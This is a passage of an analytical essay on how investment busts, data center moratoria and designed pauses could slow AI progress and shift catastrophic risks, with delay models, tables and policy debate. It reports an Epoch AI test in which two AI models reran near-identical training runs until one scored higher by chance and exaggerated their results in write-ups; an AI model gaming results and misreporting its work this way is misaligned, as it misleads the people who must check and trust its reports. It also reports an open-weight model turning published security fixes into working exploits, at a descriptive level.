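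| End of year | Compute without a freeze | Compute with a freeze in year 1 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 175 | 2 |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 8 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 800 | 12 |

When the freeze ends, compute is only two months behind schedule. Most of the delay comes later, as sites that would have been started during the freeze fail to open. Politicians and AI companies who reviewed the freeze after a year might therefore conclude that it had done nothing. In the core model, AI falls behind by the same number of months as compute.

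The actual delay from a US freeze would probably be shorter, because sites that opened a year late would contain newer chips and about a quarter of the capacity due worldwide in 2027 is outside the United States. The delay could be longer if lenders abandoned projects during the freeze and developers had to start again. A freeze that also stopped work on unfinished sites would cause the whole delay at once.

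### What labs could improve without new buildings

A building freeze doesn't stop researchers from improving algorithms. The paper's estimates imply that algorithm quality has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, although the confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Under the second equation, progress would continue even if experimental compute stopped growing. With β set at 1 for illustration, algorithm quality would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage, improving 2.3-fold in the first year of the freeze and about 1.6-fold in the second.

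A lab can also shift chips from experiments to training. In one of its calculations, the paper assumes that training uses about a tenth of research compute. Doubling that share to a fifth would at first lengthen the time horizon of the lab's models by about 37%, equal to three months of progress at the old pace or two at the new one. The lab could do this only a few times before it ran short of chips for experiments, and the shift would later slow its algorithmic progress.

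Developers can also improve finished models, and Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from this later work. One simple technique is to let a model retry a task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If someone could reliably check the answers, unlimited retries would raise its success rate from about half to two-thirds, but no higher, because it can't do the remaining tasks.

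New data would help too. Labs can pay experts to write harder training problems, or learn from the tasks customers bring. But the experiments needed to test a new data set also take some compute.

### What changes if AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out researchers is contestable, and they include them in an appendix. Research then depends on both experimental compute and labor, with labor having about twice the weight (exponents of 0.33 for compute and 0.67 for labor). OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and an eightfold gain in the time horizon would take 38 months instead of 42.

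The correction is small because companies hire people slowly, but AI labor could grow much faster. Suppose compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, as fast as the horizon grows when it doubles every seven months. Research labor would then have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to cancel out a halving of compute growth. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If research labor per engineer rose as much as merged code, spreading that increase over two years and adding staff growth like OpenAI's would give labor growth of 4.5-fold a year. But Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and writing code is only part of research.

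In software-only acceleration, AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress quickens without more chips. The core model rules this out by assumption, but the version with labor can show what conditions it would require.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling algorithm quality lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. By the paper's estimates, doubling the researchers eventually improves algorithms by 0.64 of a doubling (0.67 × 0.95). That adds 0.64 of a doubling in researchers, which improves algorithms by a further 0.41 of a doubling, and so on. Each round is smaller than the one before, so progress slows. Progress would accelerate only if the 0.64 figure were above 1.

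Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute would not stop such an acceleration until late in the process. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them better and abandon failures sooner. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. In the example, this alone raises the figure from 0.64 to 0.95, because each doubling of algorithm quality would double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. If each new generation of AI researchers were also smarter than the last, the figure could pass 1.

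Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether labor can replace compute in AI research. It can in their basic model, but in a second version, which accounts for experiments on the best models needing more compute as those models grow, extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. The answer therefore depends on whether labs can learn what they need from small experiments, and records from four companies are too little evidence to settle that.

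### Epoch AI's test of AI-invented training methods

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI of whether AI can do a research project from start to finish. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the type of chip used for AI) and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch AI chose a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method.

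Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. After adjusting for that, the figure was 15%, and Sol seemed to have reached it by copying older methods. Fable's technique didn't help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and in their write-ups both exaggerated how new and useful the work was. A lab would need people to check every such result, which would reduce the labor that AI saves.

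Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also failed to match its results, so carrying out a good idea was difficult for them too. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Other evidence suggests that AI has trouble with the less mechanical parts of research. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

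AI can still speed up research that people direct. Earlier in November, METR had reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The two findings are compatible, because an AI that can't invent a good training method may still write the code and run the experiments for a person who can.

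### The range of delays

The last table shows how much later an eightfold gain would come if compute growth halved and stayed halved. In the fourth row, algorithms account for about 48% of past growth in the horizon and keep improving at the same rate no matter how few chips a lab has. In the fifth row, AI also doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, with or without the slowdown.

| Assumption | Delay at the seven-month pace | Delay at the four-month pace |
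|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks need ever more compute | more than 21 months | more than 12 months |
| Core model | 21 months | 12 months |
| Human researchers matter too | 17 months | 10 months |
| Algorithms improve regardless of compute | 7 months | 4 months |
| AI also doubles algorithmic progress | 3 months | 2 months |
| Software-only acceleration | perhaps close to none | perhaps close to none |

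A compute slowdown could be hard to notice because AI progress could still speed up, just by less than it would have otherwise. In the fifth row, at the seven-month pace, an eightfold gain would take 17 months with the slowdown and 14 without it, both less than the 21 months it used to take.

A one-year building freeze would cost up to 12 months in the core model and about 6 if algorithms improve regardless of compute.

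The third and fourth rows are the most plausible for the next year or two. Epoch AI's test is evidence that software-only acceleration hasn't begun, at least in the models it covered. The recent speedup is evidence against the first two rows, because compute growth probably can't fully explain it. At the current four-month pace, halving compute growth would delay an eightfold gain by 4 to 10 months if the third or fourth row is right.

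## Strategic arguments: would the extra time make AI safer?

Delaying AI by a few months does not by itself make a catastrophe less likely. People who would welcome a slowdown on safety grounds rely on three premises:

- Safety research and public institutions get better at handling AI as time passes.
- The slowdown holds back dangerous capabilities more than it holds back safety work.
- AI doesn't advance so fast afterward that it cancels the gain.

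If all three conditions hold, the world will be better prepared when AI reaches any given level of capability. But investors who stop lending and towns that ban data centers have other aims, so the slowdowns they cause may not meet these conditions.

### Whether safety improves with time

The basic case for delay, which Carlsmith gives in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that developers need time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. AI systems could speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but the research would still take some time.

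*AI pause will likely backfire* uses the history of alignment research to argue that the field might stall if AI stopped improving. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked on theory and toy problems, and most of their results were poor, according to the essay.

The years before 2020 are a weak guide to a slowdown today, because researchers now have capable models and would keep them. They would only wait longer for stronger ones, which matters if the most dangerous behavior appears only in those stronger models.

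Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) but before they deploy it. Researchers could then study the real system for the first time. In his model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year and then slows. These rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a month of delay today would improve safety less than a month of delay just after AGI is built.

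Governments also have to use the time. The studies that New York ordered for its data center pause won't help anyone control a dangerous model. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that even to solve the local problems, officials must use a pause to collect data and make companies disclose more.

### How much safety work accompanies each advance

A slowdown helps if researchers get more safety work done for each advance in AI:

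safety work per advance = pace of safety work ÷ pace of AI progress

If a slump cuts AI progress to 50% and safety work to 80% of their normal pace, each advance comes with 1.6 times the usual safety work. If safety work instead falls to 40%, each advance comes with only 0.8 times the usual amount, and the slump has made AI more dangerous.

On the most plausible estimates for the next year or two, halving compute growth would slow AI progress to between 55% and 75% of its normal pace, so 12 months of progress would take 16 to 22 months. Losing 25% of safety work would cancel the benefit of a four-month delay, and losing 45% would cancel the benefit of a ten-month delay.

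Safety researchers need chips to train and test the models they study. A chip shortage may slow safety work only a little if people do most of it, but could slow it as much as other AI work if AI systems do most of it.

### How a bust could weaken safety work

*AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (Todd, 2024) focuses mainly on how a crash could reduce funding for AI safety. Many funders own shares in AI companies, including Anthropic, and their other investments would probably fall in the same crash.

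Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, 40% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. AI shares then fall by 60%, as Nvidia's did in 2022, and everything else falls by 25%. The foundation has $6.1 billion left, and its yearly giving drops by 39%, from $500 million to $305 million. If all safety work shrank by as much, the longer delay would still help slightly, but the shorter one would do net harm. The actual drop in safety work would probably be smaller, because labs and governments also pay for safety research and a foundation can give away a larger share in a bad year.

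Todd expects longer timelines to offset some of the damage. Some donors hold AI shares so that they have the most money when AI advances fastest. This strategy, called mission hedging, fails if share prices crash while AI keeps improving, which could happen because companies have already paid for much of the next few years' compute.

In the comments on Todd's post, Greg Colbourn urged donors to sell their AI shares, mainly because someone whose fortune depends on AI companies has a reason to oppose a pause. Todd shared the worry, but replied that selling would give up most of the money donors could make if AI transforms the economy, and wouldn't protect them from a crash that hit other investments.

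Labs might cut safety staff as well. Work that prevents errors or blocks misuse helps sell a product, so it is fairly secure. Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers brings in no revenue, so a lab short of cash could postpone it. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* notes that even without a bust, OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people.

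People who warned of fast progress could also lose credibility. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that experts on advanced AI earned their influence by correctly predicting that it would improve faster than most people expected. A crash would look like evidence against them even if AI kept improving, and policymakers keep notes of what advisers told them. Leicht recommends that advocates who relied on aggressive forecasts stay quiet for a while, since explaining what they meant would only remind people of the forecasts.

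This danger has probably shrunk since Todd and Leicht wrote. Advocates can now point to a wave of cyberattacks, which would still be evidence of harm if Nvidia's share price fell. Warnings about misalignment in future models still depend on forecasts and would be easier to dismiss.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* also predicts that funders and talented young people would leave the field. It expects the field to gain time, because a bust would show that language models don't lead to AGI. But the essay also says that AI could transform the economy while cheap competing models keep AI companies from earning enough. A bust caused by that competition would be very little evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive.

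### How a bust could help

A weaker industry might be easier to regulate. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* predicts that executives short of money would struggle to resist new rules, while journalists and the public turned against them. It argues that campaigning after a crash is better than waiting for an AI disaster, since by then models would be more powerful and many people might already have died.

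A reply to that essay doubts that much outrage would follow, because investors in risky companies are used to losses, people would keep using AI, and a larger company would buy a failing lab. The buyer might well be Microsoft or Google, which have at least as much influence in Washington as any lab they would buy.

A bust could also free talented people for safety work, which usually can't match the pay at leading labs, but they might not choose it. One risk, according to the essay, is that researchers who no longer had to ship products would use cheap leftover chips to explore new AI designs and could find one that needs much less compute.

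Leicht thinks a small bust could have one benefit if serious experts keep their credibility. Policymakers now tend to judge AI by the products they see, but some of the greatest risks come from models that labs use internally. Sales figures would be a poor guide to those risks whether the market is booming or slumping.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is a supply of chips, or of money waiting to buy them, that would let AI advance unusually fast once a slowdown ends. For example, suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and normally doubles it every year, but a slump halves its growth for two years.

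| Months needed | No slump | Slump, then normal growth | Slump, then full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 200 units | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| From 200 to 800 units | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 48 | 36 |

If the lab catches up fully, it reaches 800 units on the original schedule, so researchers gain no time overall. They have an extra year with the weaker models and one year less with the stronger ones. If Bostrom is right that safety research becomes more productive close to AGI, that could be worse than no slump.

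A crash leaves cheap chips, and bankruptcies can concentrate compute in fewer companies without adding to the world's total. If three labs have 100 units of compute each and one buys out the other two, its largest training run could be three times as big. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects survivors such as Google to have their pick of the failed companies' researchers and nearly finished data centers.

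A moratorium would instead leave companies with money. The hyperscalers' older businesses would keep earning, and the companies could buy land and arrange power supplies while they waited. Researchers would also keep improving algorithms, which could make every new chip more useful. But data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build, so even a rich company would need more than a year to catch up.

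Developers would catch up fastest after a slowdown of a year or two, when their chips are still recent, their staff haven't left and suppliers are ready to deliver. After five or six years, most of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives, engineers would have found other work, and chipmakers might have canceled new factories. Investors could stay away even longer, as they did after Britain's railway mania. A long bust leaves less of an overhang, but safety researchers would also have to get through years of reduced funding.

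### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most deaths from disease and aging. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. Building it immediately then raises their life expectancy if:

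(1 − risk that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. But this compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and a slowdown only postpones it.

The harm from waiting a year is much smaller. About 62 million people would die, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay has to lower the risk of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. (Bostrom's model assumes a higher death rate of 2.5% a year, which raises the threshold to as much as 2.5 points.) If the risk starts at 20%, a year of productive safety research could plausibly lower it that much, but a year in which safety teams lose their funding might not.

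The threshold falls if superintelligence would save fewer people. It falls sharply for anyone who gives weight to future generations, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a year's delay would barely affect them.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If the wait is longer, more people die while safety research brings smaller and smaller gains. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, including an overhang, a recession that makes people more hostile to one another, and development moving to less careful countries or companies.

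Critics answer that many items on the list describe failed pauses, and that a well-designed pause would also stop companies from stockpiling chips and improving algorithms. That is a fair defense of such a pause, but not of an economic slump, which wouldn't stop companies from doing either.

### The dispute over Sanders's moratorium

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers nationwide. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's Senate office presents the bill as "a reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. But people who feared an AI catastrophe disagreed about whether to support it.

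That month, critics on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that even a full year's freeze might delay the best models by only months. They said existing data centers would keep running and industry lobbyists would push Congress to repeal the ban. They also saw no plan for using the time.

But they worried most that a ban proposed by a left-wing senator and backed by people angry about water use could make AI safety look like a partisan cause with weak arguments. Republicans might then reject better-designed limits on compute. Instead of a ban, the critics wanted to teach legislators about AI-designed bioweapons and work toward an international treaty against superintelligence. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht also rejected a pause and preferred to adjust the current course.

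Nat Purser, a policy advocate, objected to the conditions for ending the moratorium. According to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Congress would have to require government review of AI products before release. It would also have to pass protections against job loss and higher electricity bills, give communities a veto over data centers, ban subsidies and require union labor. The moratorium could therefore continue even after Congress had passed a good safety law, if legislators couldn't agree on the union labor requirement. Purser would rather fund a government institute with the power to test the most advanced models, and protect employees who report dangers.

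Defenders of the bill replied that Purser had underrated its limits on chip exports. The bill would block sales of advanced chips to countries without similar laws, and one reader called this the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office was offering. In the exchange on Asterisk, Purser agreed with that description but thought the United States should not use its influence over chip supplies to make other countries adopt American labor and environmental priorities.

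Other defenders cared more about public attention than about the delay. Someone who comes to a meeting about electricity bills may hear for the first time that AI could escape human control. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* says a moratorium isn't good policy, but would accept parts of one to strengthen an alliance with data center opponents. Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, saw a moratorium as a threat that could make the industry accept milder rules. If the White House's limited approach failed, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "plan B is Bernie at the moment."

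Some commenters on LessWrong also argued that a Congress that had restricted AI once might be quicker to close loopholes and go further, and that other governments would see that the United States was willing to stop. Bostrom, by contrast, fears that people who see no benefit from an early pause will refuse a later one that matters more. A building freeze is especially prone to this problem because most of the delay it causes comes after it ends.

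### After the November elections

Sanders's support does not seem to have made data center moratoria unacceptable to Republicans so far. New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, called for one and won reelection. A week later, Senator Josh Hawley urged his fellow Republicans to pass a national moratorium before they lost their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). But restricting data centers and restricting AI research are separate causes, and support for one may not carry over to the other.

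David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that voters already want a pause on AI development itself, and he cites several polls in support. The ballot measures can't show this because they were about data centers. In TrueDot's October survey, only 15% of respondents named harms from AI as their leading worry about data centers.

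Politicians have at least begun to propose limits on AI itself. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. After the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Democrats to put both on their agenda for the first day of the new Congress. This fits the view that a data center moratorium can lead to stronger measures, although the cyberattacks may have done more to change politicians' minds.

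### Unplanned slowdowns and pauses designed for safety

A pause that people design for safety could avoid some of the problems of a slump or a building ban.

| | Investment bust | Data center moratorium | Pause designed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the timing | Nobody | Politicians responding to voters | Governments or labs responding to signs of danger |
| What can continue | Whatever investors and customers will pay for | AI research on existing chips | Safety research and approved uses of AI |
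| What ends it | Investors regain confidence | A fixed date, an election or a deal on local complaints | Evidence that developers can control more capable AI |

The best time to stop compute growth is hard to choose, even if safety is the only goal. One commenter on LessWrong used a forecasting model to estimate when AI could fully automate coding. Permanently stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed the date from 2030 to 2039, but stopping it at the start of 2029 delayed the date only to 2031. An earlier stop may therefore add many more months, though Bostrom would expect each month to be less valuable.

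A lab could instead wait for a warning sign. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" risk level, until it can build better controls. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed that line, though the company had not confirmed it. A company that judges its own models has a strong incentive to decide it can continue. According to Fudan University, Anthropic has proposed that leading labs slow down or pause together. This would make it easier for each of them to stop.

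Exempting safety research from a pause is also difficult, because safety researchers need to experiment on advanced models and developers can use what they learn to make AI more capable. Carlsmith considers this one of the hardest parts of designing a pause. Labs could relabel their ordinary work as safety research if the rules are too loose, but rules that are too strict would stop safety research as well.

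Krueger wants to build the restriction into the chips. Under a plan he developed with a team of 26 researchers, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Hospitals and businesses could keep using AI, and factories would not build up a stock of training chips for when the pause ended. Governments would also have to control existing chips. Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them, but that would require cooperation that governments have not yet shown.

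*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. This is a better condition for ending a pause than a fixed date, but someone has to decide when developers have met it. The pause might never end if the decision-maker demanded certainty, or might end too soon if they depended on companies for evidence.

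Carlsmith wants governments to prepare ways to slow AI before they know whether they will need them, which he calls building the brakes. A bust could make some of this preparation easier, though governments would still have to do it. Companies with idle chips would lose less by letting inspectors count them, and engineers laid off from AI labs could help governments learn what to look for.

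## Comparing scenarios: how slowdowns change the mix of catastrophic risks

A slowdown can make one kind of AI catastrophe less likely and another more likely. The balance depends on whether the slowdown comes from a shortage of money for AI, a shortage of places to build data centers, or limits on employers' freedom to use AI.

In a worldwide investment bust, lenders and shareholders stop paying for new compute in every country. Under US-only building limits, states or Congress delay new American data centers while other countries keep building. Under labor rules, governments or unions restrict how employers use AI to replace staff, but labs can keep training models.

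The scenarios would slow AI by very different amounts. If a bust halved compute growth, 12 months of progress would probably take 16 to 22 months. The state limits that followed the November elections delay roughly 12% of one year's new US capacity, which would set AI back by about a month. Labor rules on today's scale would hardly slow research.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose AI has five capability steps left, and each step carries a 2% risk of a misalignment catastrophe if developers spend a year on it. Misuse adds 0.5% every year. These numbers are invented, and the table adds up the risks until AI reaches the fifth step.

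| | Years | Misalignment | Misuse | Total | Misuse's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year per step | 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Two years per step, safety work per step doubles | 10 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Two years per step, but a bust halves yearly safety work | 10 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 33% |

In the second row, researchers have twice as long to prepare for each step, and the example assumes that this halves the misalignment risk. The world also spends five more years exposed to misuse, so the total falls by only 2.5 points. In the third row, each step gets the same safety work as it would have without a slowdown. The extra years of misuse remain, and the bust has made the world more dangerous. (Adding percentages slightly overstates the totals. Multiplying the chances of surviving each step and each year gives 11.8%, 9.6% and 14.0%.)

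At two years per step, the slowdown lowers total risk as long as yearly safety work falls by less than a third. A longer slowdown can raise the total again. At four years per step, with safety work at its normal yearly rate, misalignment risk would fall to 2.5%, but misuse risk would reach 10%, bringing the total back to 12.5%.

The result also depends on when we stop counting the risk. After five calendar years, the world in the second row would have run a risk of only 5%, but half the steps would remain. A politician who cares about the next five years would see a larger benefit than someone who cares about getting through all five steps.

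The weakest assumption is that the misuse rate stays constant. If defenders used the extra years to halve that rate, the second row would total 7.5%. But the rate could also rise as dangerous models reached more people.

### Open-weight models keep spreading

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can do these things once copies of an open-weight model are on other people's computers. A slowdown may delay the next model, but it doesn't remove those copies.

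The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap is widening again.

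AISI treats the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A slowdown could lengthen or shorten that time. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind. If a worldwide bust halved the pace of AI progress everywhere, they would take 12 months to reach the closed models' current level, giving defenders twice as long. If US limits halved the pace of only the leading American labs, open-weight developers who kept their normal pace would close the gap completely in 12 months. They would probably slow down as they drew level, because they could no longer learn from a stronger model. Labor rules wouldn't change the gap much.

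There is good evidence that open-weight models can already help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave those fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the cyberattack and dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

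Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison. A bust might make closed AI more expensive without pricing many attackers out, and it might push ordinary customers toward open models, which no company monitors for misuse.

Some developers are taking precautions. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. Attackers may be able to train such abilities back in. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the training data resists such retraining about ten times better than defenses added afterward, although it can also weaken useful abilities.

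They also warn that each release may add an acceptably small risk while the total becomes large. This is a good reason to expect yearly misuse risk to rise during a long slowdown. But the tests measure what models can do, and nobody knows how quickly that ability leads to disasters that kill millions. The 0.5% in the example could be far too high or too low.

### Accidents in a worldwide bust

A bust has the widest range of possible effects on misalignment. It could bring the longest delay, but it might also end safety funding. A lab near bankruptcy would have a strong reason to release a model its own testers doubted. If it had only three months of cash left, three more months of testing might force it to close, while a rich company would just lose some sales.

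Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which US companies short of money lay off staff, raise prices and look for more defense contracts. The scenario assumes that language models were reaching a plateau, which has turned out to be wrong, but a bust caused by too much debt would create the same pressures. A lab that moved from office software to military intelligence or autonomous weapons would be doing work in which a single error can kill people.

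The companies that buy AI could also test it less carefully. Suppose an electricity company plans to test an AI system for six months, with engineers watching, before the system controls part of the grid. In a slump, the company might test for only six weeks and dismiss the engineers, who were the most likely to notice a fault. Or it might cancel the project to save money, in which case the system couldn't cause an accident. A bust could therefore lead to fewer new uses of AI but more accidents per use.

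Nobody seems to have measured AI accidents at companies in financial trouble, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, especially smaller ones. Airlines had to meet detailed federal safety rules even then. Most companies that use AI have no equivalent rules, so cost-cutting could affect safety more at those companies, though this is a guess from an analogy.

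A failing lab could also lose control of its model weights. Its creditors might sell them to the highest bidder, or the lab might spend less on security, which would make theft easier. Thieves would get some of the most capable models and could remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centers may be unable to resist the best-resourced attackers.

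### Fewer owners, state control and unrest

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owns about a quarter, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. If one of those two labs failed, the cloud companies would still have the chips and could train their own models on them.

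Surviving labs could also expand without building data centers. Epoch AI finds that the top labs do not yet use much of the world's AI compute. In a bust, other customers might give up rented chips, and a lab with cash could take them over within weeks. Progress would then rebound faster than if labs had to wait for construction.

Having fewer labs could reduce misalignment risk. In a 2013 model of a race to build powerful AI, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, because each team skimps on safety to finish first. Three companies could also agree on a pause more easily than six. But structural risk would probably rise. If hospitals, banks and the army all depended on one supplier, a government would find it hard to punish that supplier or order it to switch a model off. Researchers have measured the concentration of chips,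 but any claim that it raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe is conjecture.

If the government rescued a failing lab, it might also take control. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it pushed out the chief executive and came to own about 61% of the company. It sold its last shares in 2013. A government with that much control over an AI lab could insist on safety tests that investors had resisted. It could also use the models to watch its critics, and fewer people would be able to refuse. If it wanted its money back, it would also have a reason to rush the next release.

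Unrest is the least certain of these effects. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth studied European countries from 1919 to 2008 and found more riots, demonstrations and other unrest when governments cut spending. A deep AI bust could reduce tax revenue and lead to such cuts. A government facing riots might neglect AI safety or cooperate less with other countries, but the link between unrest and an AI catastrophe is speculative.

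### Would US limits help China?

Opponents of building limits often warn that such limits would give China the lead in AI. That could happen only if Chinese labs were close enough to catch up and had enough chips to pull ahead.

By one measure, Chinese models are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on December 3 the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so the real gap could be larger.

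Other measures show a larger gap. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis made its main index harder and kept more of the questions secret, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to twelfth, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65 (祁瑞峰, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). Chinese models therefore look closest on tests their developers could prepare for.

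A one-year freeze on all new US construction might delay American AI by 6 to 12 months. If Chinese labs kept their normal pace, that delay could erase most or all of the American lead. The limits states have imposed so far would reduce the lead very little.

China's shortage of chips makes it unlikely that Chinese labs would then pull far ahead. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output will provide roughly 1/25 as much compute. Even if Nvidia's sales halved, it would still supply about 12 times as much compute as Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, mainly because export controls keep the most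 advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

The rest of the supply chain is catching up unevenly. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips now have more than half of the Chinese market, but labs there still train their best models mostly on Nvidia chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough so they don't sit idle. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes this memory in volume.

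Smuggling adds to China's AI compute, but not enough to close the gap. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or compute rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022). At the median estimate of 660,000, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute, and the country would still have less than a tenth of the world's.

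Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed within months of the leaders. They have found efficient training methods and used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A lab that depends on distillation has less to learn when the leader slows down, so I think a long US freeze would be more likely to let China catch up than to give it a large lead.

### Relocation, lost customers and the race

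Nat Purser argues in Asterisk that a moratorium would send data centers to friendlier countries, and that the United States would lose the influence that comes from hosting them. Purser mentions a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase of 2.3 gigawatts is about 6% of what SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027 alone, so the Gulf states couldn't absorb a large American shortfall soon.

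Many relocated data centers would also still belong to American companies. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Relocation would help China mainly if the chips were smuggled into China or if Chinese companies rented them abroad. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

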